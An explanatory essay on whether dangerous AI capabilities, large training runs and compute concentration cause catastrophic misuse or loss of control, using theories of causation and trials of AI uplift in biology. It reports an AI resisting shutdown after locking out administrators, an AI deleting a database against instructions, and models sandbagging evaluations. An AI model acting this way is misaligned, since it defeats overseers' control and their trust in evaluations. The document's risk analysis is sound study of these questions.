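# Whether the precursors of catastrophic AI misuse or loss of control are causes or only conducive conditions

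## What does it mean to ask whether a precursor is a cause?

A precursor of an AI catastrophe is a development that people expect to come before the catastrophe, whether or not it helps cause it. The three most discussed precursors are AI systems with dangerous levels of capability, very large training runs, and the concentration of computing power in few hands. The feared catastrophes are harms on the scale of mass casualties or very large damage, and they can result from misuse or loss of control. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop or correct it.

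Whether the precursors cause catastrophic misuse or loss of control is a separate question from whether they come first. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls certain capabilities "precursors to risks" and notes that AI companies test for them as such. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) uses "precursory capabilities" for abilities that appear on the way to more dangerous ones. Both terms imply only that the capabilities come first, which is weak evidence of causation. *Failure to define low back pain as a disease or an episode*, a review of medical research, makes the general point that one factor can precede another without causing it.

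### The outcomes and the precursors

In Chin's misuse scenario, a developer releases a biological design tool, an AI model that helps researchers design biological molecules and organisms. A malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen, which causes an epidemic. The scenario is hypothetical, but people have had such a motive. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 1995, its members released a poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult had no AI, but AI might add uplift to such a plot, meaning an improvement in a person's success at a harmful task compared with the best alternative, such as a textbook or a search engine.

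Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, discuss a loss-of-control scenario from earlier work in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the affected systems offline, but the AI system resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. Stix and colleagues also mention an AI system that deleted a whole database after its user had told it not to modify the code. They class such events as "deviation", which is harmful but easy to contain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition matters for any causal claim because a factor that clearly causes deleted databases may not cause the hospital scenario.

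One precursor is a dangerous capability, which is an ability of an AI system that could be used for, or lead to, large-scale harm. Developers often set levels for such abilities in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Another precursor is compute concentration, in which a few companies or states hold a large share of the computing power (compute) used to train or run AI systems. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

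These precursors are not independent. Bengio and colleagues report that more training compute still improves capabilities, though developers get a growing part of their gains from techniques applied after the initial training. The European Union's AI Act relies on this link when it presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But the Act defines that risk mainly in terms of capabilities, as drafters of the accompanying Code of Practice point out in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. So if large training runs matter for catastrophe, it is probably because of what the resulting models can do. Concentration is a separate matter, since it concerns who holds the compute rather than how much of it exists.

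### Four roles in a house fire

A house burned down at the end of a dry summer after someone dropped a lit match on the sofa. There was oxygen in the room, as there always is, and a neighbour saw smoke at the window before she saw flames.

In a fire started by a match, the match is a cause, a factor that would change the probability of the outcome if it alone were changed. The oxygen is a precondition, a factor without which the outcome could not occur by a given pathway. The dry summer is a risk factor, a condition associated with a higher probability of fire, whether or not changing the weather would lower that probability. The smoke is an indicator, an observation that signals higher risk without contributing to it.

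Four tests help to tell the roles apart. The last concerns a common cause, a third factor that produces both the precursor and the outcome and so makes them look causally linked. Holding that factor fixed means comparing only cases in which it is the same.

| Test | Match (cause) | Oxygen (precondition) | Dry summer (risk factor) | Smoke (indicator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome need it? | No, a faulty wire would do | Yes | No | No, the fire makes the smoke |
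| Would removing it lower the probability? | Yes | Yes, to zero | Probably, if damp timber resists flame | No |
| Would adding it raise the probability? | Yes | Hardly, since the air already holds enough | Probably | No |
| Does the link survive once common causes are held fixed? | Yes | Yes, but air varies so little that fire records would not show it | Perhaps only in part, since hot weather also brings out barbecues | No, the smouldering sofa accounts for both |

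These roles overlap. Without oxygen there is no fire, so oxygen meets the definition of a cause just given. Yet most people would resist saying that oxygen caused the fire, and philosophers have long argued over whether that resistance reflects a real distinction. The dry summer may be a cause too. If dryness makes the timber catch, it is also a conducive condition, meaning a factor that makes the outcome easier or more likely but does not itself start it. But if the extra fires in dry summers all come from barbecues, wetting the timber would do little to prevent them.

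A factor's role also depends on the outcome. Smoke does not help burn a house down, but it can kill the people inside, so it can be a cause if the outcome of interest is deaths. The role also depends on the pathway to the outcome. An AI system with dangerous biological knowledge is a precondition of an attack that relies on that system's help, but not of mass poisoning in general, since Aum Shinrikyo poisoned many people without one.

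Oxygen, one of the entries in the table, is present in houses that burn and in houses that don't, so a statistical comparison of houses would not reveal that fires need it. The same is true of any precondition that every case shares, however much depends on it. If every leading AI model came out of a very large training run, we could learn little about whether large runs matter by comparing those models.

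### The trouble with "risk factor"

Medicine has used the term "risk factor" for decades without settling whether it implies causation. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, argue that the term confuses prediction with explanation. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* examined 66 medical articles and found that 59 used the term, some with an unstated causal meaning, for instance by treating a risk factor as something to intervene on. The back-pain review defines a risk factor as causal, whereas the definition that *PROTOCOL: Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* takes from the work of Kraemer and colleagues requires only that the factor precede and predict the outcome. The weaker definition is better for AI because it leaves open whether a precursor is a cause.

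Heart disease research shows why it matters whether a predictor is also a cause. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* compares two substances in the blood that both predict heart disease. With LDL cholesterol, the risk rises with the dose and the length of exposure, and lowering it reduces the number of heart attacks and similar events. With C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, the risk goes up by a factor of 1.33 for each standard deviation of the measured level. But some people carry genes that raise this protein from birth, independently of how they live. They should have more heart disease if the protein causes it, but they do not (the corresponding factor is 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.13). The protein is therefore only an indicator, at least for this disease, and a drug that did nothing except lower it would be unlikely to prevent heart disease.

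That comparison passes the fourth test with real data, from an evidence base that includes more than two million participants for cholesterol. There are no past AI catastrophes to compare, so researchers have to use surrogate outcomes and near misses. Surrogate outcomes are measurable results that stand in for the outcome of interest, and near misses are events that could have become serious incidents but did not.

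### Capability, propensity and affordance

So far "capability" has meant anything about an AI system that might be dangerous, which is too broad. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "tried" makes the definition conditional and does not imply that the system has an inner life. A capability is what the system can do under favourable conditions, including things it has never done and may never do.

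A propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. More capability ordinarily means more success on a task, while a propensity can be excessive or deficient. For example, an assistant with too little caution does harm, and one with too much refuses reasonable requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a way of measuring propensities in which success is most likely when a propensity falls inside an ideal band. In its experiments, which pushed six families of language models towards more or less of a given tendency, propensity and capability together predicted behaviour on new tasks better than either did alone. These were benchmark tasks and nothing like a catastrophe, but the result is evidence against inferring a model's behaviour from its capability scores.

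An affordance is something a model's surroundings let it do, through tools, permissions, internet access and the like, and is not a property of the model itself. Stix and colleagues list permissions separately, and their example shows why this can be useful, since a system may have the technical access to read a social media site but lack the authorisation to publish on it. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to consider all these sources of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity and access to tools as an example of an affordance.

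Bengio and colleagues say loss of control would require three things: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Capability alone, they write, is "not sufficient". On this account all three are preconditions, and none is more of a trigger than the others. Stix and colleagues instead group capabilities, affordances and permissions into a "state of vulnerability", which they call a necessary precondition and compare to sitting on a powder keg. Either misalignment, meaning a propensity to act against what developers or users intend, or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control. The two groups could agree on every fact and still disagree about which factor to call the cause. Both accounts are conceptual, and neither is based on an observed catastrophe.

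In misuse, the model's own propensity matters less because a human supplies the intention. It still matters, because a model that tends to refuse dangerous requests is less useful to a poisoner than an equally capable one that complies.

### A source of risk is not yet a risk

When companies report on the dangers of a new AI model, they mostly report what it can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". They use the definition of risk common in safety engineering, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A capability score measures neither. It is one input to a risk model, which must also describe who might attack, what they would target and what steps would lead to harm.

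A toy calculation makes the gap visible. For a given kind of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

Suppose an AI assistant doubles an attack's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 (the figures are invented). If fifty people try over a decade, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 1. If nobody tries, it stays at zero. The risk therefore depends on how many people try, even when the model and its test scores are the same.

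Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk modelling has to go beyond isolated capability measures and represent how harm would arise. Chin places capability at the start of each misuse pathway as the hazard, or potential source of harm, which may lead to an event and then its consequences. Chin acknowledges that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

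Capabilities can still be causes, since the point here is about measurement. A source of risk can be a cause in the full sense, as the doubling is in the toy example whenever somebody tries.

### What the classification decides

In medicine, Schooling and Jones write, predictors identify the people who need an intervention, and causes identify what to intervene on. An indicator that isn't a cause is worth watching, but changing it doesn't change the outcome. Scores on AI capability tests are indicators of this kind. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions, although the models' capabilities had not changed.

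Removing a precondition blocks the pathway that needs it, even when nobody would call that precondition the cause. Because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could produce loss of control, or at what level, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting preconditions instead, namely the affordances and permissions a system gets and the settings in which people deploy it. The most obvious cause is also not always the best place to act. In Chin's scenario of gradual loss of control, generally capable AI systems displace human labour until people lose their autonomy. Capability starts this process, but it is also what people want from the technology, so Chin expects most of the useful measures to apply later in the process, to how society absorbs the systems.

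Whether a precursor counts as a cause also matters for deciding who is responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues want the law to hold developers liable for damage that their systems cause, which requires some account of when the system, and not just its user, caused the damage. Bengio and colleagues add that where several AI agents interact, it may be hard to establish even when and how a failure occurred. In the house fire, the person who dropped the match is responsible, and nobody is responsible for the oxygen. A shopkeeper who sold the matches to a known arsonist is a harder case, and the developer of a dangerously capable model seems much more like the shopkeeper than like the oxygen or the person who dropped the match.

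## What separates a cause from a condition that only helps?

In the house fire, the match looked like the cause and the oxygen like a condition. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought this difference came from the person asking, not from the fire. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he held that the cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions, so the match, the oxygen and the sofa are all parts of it. In *Causes versus enabling conditions* (1991), the psychologists Cheng and Novick quote his complaint about the "capricious manner" in which people pick out one condition and call it the cause.

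If Mill was right, much of the dispute over whether AI capabilities cause catastrophes or only help them along is about words. Other writers think the difference is real but disagree about what it is. One invented case can help test their answers.

A small group wants to start an epidemic. It has money, a rented laboratory and a member with some training in biology, but its work keeps failing. The group then consults an AI model that anyone can pay to use. With the model's help, it produces and releases a pathogen, nobody notices in time, and thousands of people die. Without the model, the group would have given up.

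### Every condition is a cause

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) gives the broadest answer, based on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently. If two events both occurred, and the second would not have occurred without the first, then the first is a cause of the second. By this test, the model's answers were a cause of the epidemic, but so were the signing of the laboratory's lease and the birth of the group's leader.

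Lewis accepts that people call one cause "the" cause because it is abnormal, or under human control, or bad, or just what they want to talk about. He calls these principles of "invidious discrimination" and says he has nothing to add about them. In *Causal Explanation*, he counts an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner all as causes of a single car crash.

Baltimore (2011) discusses an objection to Lewis's account by the philosopher Peter Menzies. A smoker with lung cancer would not have had it without lungs, yet it is absurd to say that having lungs caused the cancer. The problem gets worse because Lewis also counts absences as causes. If the police caused the epidemic by not raiding the group's laboratory, then so did the postman, since a raid by either would have prevented it. A defender of Lewis can reply that these claims are true but pointless to make. That may be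 so, but a government deciding whether to regulate models or laboratories would want to know more than whether each is a cause in this sense.

Lewis's analysis covers particular events, but most claims about precursors are general, and he warns that general causal claims are ambiguous. "Dangerous AI capabilities cause attacks" could mean that at least one attack has such a capability among its causes, that every attack does, or that every such capability causes an attack. The invented epidemic, if it happened, would establish the first claim. Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo refutes the second, and presumably nobody believes the third. People who argue about whether capabilities cause catastrophe could easily mean different things.

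### Abnormal events and free human acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that ordinary people select causes sensibly. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that courts rely on distinctions people already draw outside the law. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains that on their view the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

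According to Cheng and Novick, two contrasts mainly separate causes from conditions. The first is between what is abnormal and what is normal. Oxygen is normally present in a house, so it is only a condition of a house fire. But if a laboratory takes special precautions to keep oxygen out and a fire starts anyway, Hart and Honoré see nothing absurd in calling the oxygen the cause. The second contrast is between a free, deliberate human act and everything else.

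Under the second contrast, the group's act caused the epidemic because the group freely chose to kill people, while the model, the lease and the inattentive police are background. This argument is probably the main reason it seems natural to say that AI only makes misuse easier. In an extreme version, only the last person to act freely is responsible for the result, along with any accomplices. The shopkeeper who sells matches to a known arsonist would then be responsible only if he counts as an accomplice, and the same would be true of the model's developer.

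Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both contrasts in experimental psychology, so Hart and Honoré seem to have described ordinary judgement well. But the free-human-act argument, though a good guide to blame, is a poor guide to prevention because the background still makes a difference. However freely the group acted, the epidemic would not have happened without the model, and a refusal from the model would have saved thousands of lives.

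Separating causes from conditions by what is abnormal gives less consistent results. If most models refuse to help with such work, a model that helps is abnormal and looks like a cause. If they all help, the model is normal and the group's intentions look like the cause instead. "Normal" can also mean proper, in which case a model that helps poisoners is abnormal even if every other model does the same.

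Cheng and Novick object to defining causes either as things that are rare or as departures from what is proper or desirable. A virus causes a disease even when the virus is common. Under the second definition, sunlight would cause the unwanted dandelions in a garden to grow but only enable the daffodils beside them to grow, which is hard to believe.

### Mackie's INUS condition

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) asks what experts mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. They don't mean that it was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also don't mean that it was sufficient on its own, because the house would not have burned if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

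But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and without the short circuit, the other two were not. Mackie concludes that the short circuit was "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". He calls this an INUS condition, after the initials of the four adjectives.

His formula for this is short. Let P be the outcome, here an epidemic of the relevant kind. Let A be the model's help. Let X be everything else that this route to the epidemic required, including the group's intention, the laboratory and the absence of a police raid. And let Y stand for all the other complete routes, such as a group with an expert biologist and no AI. Then

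P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y.

A factor A is an INUS condition of an outcome P if A and some other factors X are together sufficient for P, neither is sufficient alone, and P can also come about in other ways. Safety engineers draw a similar structure as a fault tree. People who say that A caused P on a particular occasion usually also mean that A and X were both present and that no other sufficient set of factors was.

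One advantage of this definition is that we can apply it without knowing every relevant factor. Mackie's example is that eating sweets causes tooth decay. Not everyone who eats sweets gets tooth decay, some people get it without eating any, and nobody can list all the factors. We can still know that sweets belong somewhere in the formula. Similarly, someone could have good reason to think that AI help belongs in the formula for biological attacks without being able to fill in X and Y.

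The definition doesn't separate causes from conditions, though. The laboratory and the absence of a raid are also insufficient but necessary parts of the group's route, so by this test they have the same status as the model.

Mackie separates causes from conditions that only help by the causal field, the range of cases within which we look for a difference. He considers a man with skin cancer. If we ask why the man developed it now and not earlier, the answer may be that he received a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men who received the same dose did not, the answer may be something in his constitution. It cannot be the radiation, because every man in this field received it.

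Mackie admits that it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, although we can't do both at once. So Mill's caprice remains in the choice of question, but once someone has chosen the question, the answer is a matter of fact.

### What if another model would have done?

In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) states Mackie's definition with "non-redundant" instead of "necessary", because part of a sufficient condition may be replaceable, as AI models often are. Suppose a group starts an epidemic using an AI model's answers, but would otherwise have got the same answers from a rival company's model. The epidemic would have happened without the first model. Did the first model still cause it?

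Mackie discusses two criminals, Smith and Jones, who commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent others to commit. He says their actions were a cause of the crime, because the other route required that they not act and so was never complete. Lewis reaches the same result with a chain of dependence, which he considers enough for causation even if the outcome would have come about without the first link. The epidemic depended on the group's finished plan, and the plan depended on the first model's answers, so on Lewis's account those answers were a cause of the epidemic.

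However, the first model is not a cause by the test that the match passed, because withdrawing it alone would not change the probability of an epidemic. The two verdicts are compatible because they serve different purposes. Someone investigating the epidemic would want to know which route the group took, while an official deciding whether to allow the model would want to know what difference a ban would make.

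Withdrawing both companies' models would have prevented the epidemic, so the capability the models share can pass that test even when neither model does.

### What varies and what stays the same

Cheng and Novick treat Mackie's field as a set of cases that can be counted. They call it the focal set, and it contains the cases that a causal question implicitly compares. Within this set, they calculate the proportion of cases with a given factor in which the outcome occurs, then subtract the same proportion for cases without the factor. If the difference is noticeable, the factor is a candidate cause.

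When we ask what caused a forest fire after a lightning strike, we compare that occasion with others in the same forest. Fires are more common on occasions with lightning, so lightning is a cause. Oxygen is present on every occasion, so we can't compare how often fires occur with and without it. It is an enabling condition because it makes a difference in other sets of occasions, such as one that includes airless chambers. The stones in the forest are irrelevant because they make no difference in any set.

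Cheng and Novick tested a rival explanation, that "the cause" is whatever the listener doesn't know yet, by giving 76 students a story about a woman whose plants grow better than her neighbours'. In one version her mother asks why, and in the other an alien who knows very little about plants asks. Students were more likely to mention sunlight to the alien (26% against 5%), and water too (66% against 32%). But who asked did not affect which factors they classed as causes. That depended on whether the factor differed between the gardens. The experiment is evidence about how people use the word "cause", and some psychologists still maintain that "cause" and "enable" differ in meaning whatever the comparison.

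The account has an odd consequence for AI. Suppose 1,000 groups want to start an epidemic, and half of them have access to a model with the relevant capability. If 10 of the 500 groups with access succeed and 5 of the 500 without it do, the difference in success rates is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. If that difference is large enough to notice, the capability is a cause under this account.

A few years later every model has the capability and every group has access. Now 20 of the 1,000 groups succeed. No group lacks the capability, so there is no second proportion to subtract, and the capability now counts as a background condition instead of a cause. The 20 successful groups differ from the other 980 in skill, money or luck. Yet there are five more epidemics than before, all because of the capability.

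Adding the earlier years to the focal set would make the capability a cause again. Whether a capability is just part of the background therefore depends on which cases are being compared. For example, the relevant comparison is different for the first company to release the capability than for the tenth.

### Causes that hold up and causes that steer

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, one factor causes another if changing the first, by a means that doesn't affect the second in any other way, would change the second in at least some circumstances. Oxygen, electricity and the AI model can all be causes in this sense. Woodward also grades causal relationships, and two of his grades are useful here.

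A relationship is stable if it holds when background conditions change. The link between releasing a dangerous pathogen and people falling ill is fairly stable, since it holds for many pathogens, release sites and motives. The link between a model's capability and an epidemic is much less stable, because it fails if the group using the model backs out, loses its laboratory or is caught by the police.

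Specificity concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) examines Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify the biological distinction between instructive and permissive causes. For example, when the presence of a particular protein acts as a simple switch that triggers the formation of an entire body part, biologists say that the protein merely permits the process.

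The electricity in the group's laboratory affects only whether an attack happens, while the group's decisions also affect when and where. The AI model is more like the electricity if it only helps the group read faster, and more like the group's decisions if its answers shape the plan in detail.

This suggests a more exact definition of a "conducive condition" as a cause with low stability and low specificity. But both properties come in degrees, and Woodward's account doesn't set a point at which a cause becomes a mere condition. Philosophers of biology have also disputed whether specificity is enough to justify the special place many people give genes in development. And a switch can matter a great deal, since cutting off the electricity would have stopped the group as surely as changing its mind.

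### Needed or enough

Mackie's formula treats conditions as either sufficient or not, but an AI model probably just makes an outcome more or less likely. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses two measures that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had defined earlier. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that, in a case where the factor and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that, in a case where neither occurred, the outcome would have occurred if the factor had been present.

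Let p1 be the probability that a group succeeds with the model and p0 the probability that it succeeds without. Under two assumptions,

PN = 1 − p0/p1

PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0).

The first assumption is no confounding, meaning that groups with and without the model do not differ in other ways that affect their success. The second is that the model never prevents an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

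Suppose p0 is 0.001 and p1 is 0.002, and consider 100,000 groups. 100 succeed without the model and 200 succeed with it. The 200 include the original 100, because the model never makes an attack fail. The other 100 needed the model, so PN is 100/200, or 0.5. Of the 99,900 groups that fail without the model, 100 succeed with it, so PS is 100/99,900, or about 0.001.

So a weak cause may have been needed for the harm in half the cases where harm follows it, yet almost never be enough to produce the harm. The two measures can also differ in other ways, as in these invented figures.

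| Factor | p0 | p1 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight help with a very difficult attack | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Precondition that seldom leads to harm | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Powerful trigger | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Help for groups that often succeed anyway | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Someone who says that a capability "only makes attacks easier" may be thinking of its low PS, while someone who replies that the attack would not have happened without it is talking about PN. On the figures in the first row, the first speaker is right, and the second has an even chance of being right about any given attack. Tian and Pearl point out that Cheng's later theory of causal judgement, which Cheng and Novick (2005) describe as a successor to their contrast model, measures the strength of a cause in the same way as PS. If people do judge causes this way, they will tend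 to underrate factors that are often necessary but rarely sufficient.

Both assumptions could fail for AI. More skilled groups might be more likely to use the model. If the groups that used it would have succeeded with probability 0.0016 without it, PN falls from 0.5 to 1 − 0.0016/0.002, or 0.2. The model might also spoil some attacks by giving bad advice. Tian and Pearl show that 1 − p0/p1 is then only a lower bound. With the original figures, PN could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1. It is 1 if the model ruins all 100 attacks that would have succeeded without it and makes 200 others succeed, because every successful attack then needed the model.

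Some courts treat a doubling of risk as showing that a factor more probably than not caused a particular person's disease, because the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.5 when the risk with the factor (p1) is twice the risk without it (p0). *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) stresses that this equivalence depends on assuming that the factor never prevents the disease. A more basic difficulty for biological attacks with AI is that nobody has observed enough of them to estimate p0 and p1.

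### Ord's existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the language of risk factors to the study of threats to humanity's long-term future in *The Precipice* (2020). *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* defines an existential catastrophe as any event that would destroy humanity's potential, which is a far higher bar than mass casualties. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports his estimate of a 1 in 6 chance that humanity will lose its long-term future this century, which could happen without everyone dying.

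People commonly use "existential risk factor" to mean something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A war between great powers could be one, even if it left humanity's potential intact, because it might lead countries to build dangerous weapons or stop cooperating.

Whether "existential risk factor" is a causal or statistical notion depends on how the word "raises" is read. The statistical reading requires only that catastrophe be more probable in worlds that contain the factor. Conferences on AI safety would then probably qualify, since they become more common as AI becomes more dangerous. They would not qualify on the causal reading, which requires that reducing the factor would reduce the risk, because cancelling the conferences would not reduce it. The causal reading makes more sense for deciding what humanity should work on. It is also stricter than the predictive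 definition from medicine, so a precursor could meet the medical definition without being an existential risk factor in the causal sense.

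## Do dangerous capabilities cause misuse or only make it easier?

Making misuse easier is one way of causing it. If an AI model's help enables an attack that would not otherwise have happened, or makes an attack deadlier, the capability is a cause of the harm in the sense that matters for prevention. The help makes no difference if it goes only to people who would have succeeded anyway or to people who still fail. Whether a capability causes harm therefore depends largely on where attackers get stuck.

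### Where a capability can act

An attacker has to decide to try, acquire the means, get through each technical stage and then cause harm of some size. These steps allow a finer version of the earlier toy calculation. Suppose that N people could make a serious attempt at a certain kind of attack, and that each makes t attempts on average over a decade. The attack has k stages, and s1 to sk are the chances of getting through each stage after completing the earlier ones. Then

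expected harm = N × t × (s1 × s2 × … × sk) × H,

where H is the average harm done by a successful attack. A capability could bring the attack within reach of more people, lead them to try more often, improve their chances at one or more stages, or make a successful attack worse. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar division in cybersecurity, into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable their targets are and how much is lost.

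Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, small improvements at several stages can greatly raise the overall chance. A group with a 50% chance at each of five stages succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the group succeeds almost 8% of the time. But if one stage is impossible for the group, for example because no supplier will sell it a material it needs, better odds at the other four don't help. A capability that is decisive for one group can therefore be useless to another that is blocked at a different stage.

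Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect AI to remove bottlenecks to misuse, so that one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts. Researchers have tested part of that claim in a biology laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models had begun to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

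Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

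Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They had a full laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five people without AI (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). More of the AI group completed the easiest task, growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group finished that task about six days sooner on average, and across the tasks it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

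So few people finished the sequence that the main comparison provides little evidence. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

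The result counts against a very large effect on these novices from these models, but it is compatible with a doubling of the odds of success and also with no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The estimate also gives a probability of necessity, which here is the share of the AI group's successes that would not have happened without AI. Random assignment satisfies the formula's first assumption, that there is no confounding. If AI also never caused an attempt to fail that would otherwise have worked, the share for a typical task is 1 − 1/1.42, or about 30%. The interval around the estimate allows a share from zero to 62%. AI probably did cause some attempts to fail, since the models often gave bad advice, so the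 share could be higher.

Multiplying the estimate across stages assumes that AI helps equally and independently at each one. Three stages at 1.42 each would make a novice almost three times as likely to complete a sequence, but the researchers' estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32. The figures are not strictly comparable, because 1.42 describes a hypothetical typical task, but the gap is still a reason not to make that assumption.

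The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one project. Because they were paid to try, the trial cannot show whether AI would lead more people to attempt the work.

### Was it their hands or the advice?

The weak result has two possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words, so a better chatbot might not help much. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the 2025 models may have given poor advice, which would be easier to fix in later models.

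Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks, looking at one planning decision that participants could get right without touching any equipment. According to the original analysis, 56 people had got it right but only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench, which makes the failures look like a lack of manual skill.

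But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people with a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled the participants.

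This is good evidence that bad advice held people back. It is weaker evidence about how much better novices would do today, because people with a correct plan might still have failed for other reasons, and better answers to old questions don't show how novices would do in a new trial. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, beginners' inexperience is a poor safeguard for a security policy to rely on.

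Models of the same generation helped far more with tasks done on a computer, where manual skill doesn't matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the internet. The participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, but effort alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

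The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. Part of that gap is due to the newer models. But novices also left much of the models' help unused, so uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

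Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that AI models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. How far such gains carry over into a laboratory is still unclear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether trials like Hong and colleagues' overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

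### Help for people who already know a lot

Novices may be less important to watch than well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) concludes that without safeguards the model can significantly help such groups if they want chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be sure. It concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions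 about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

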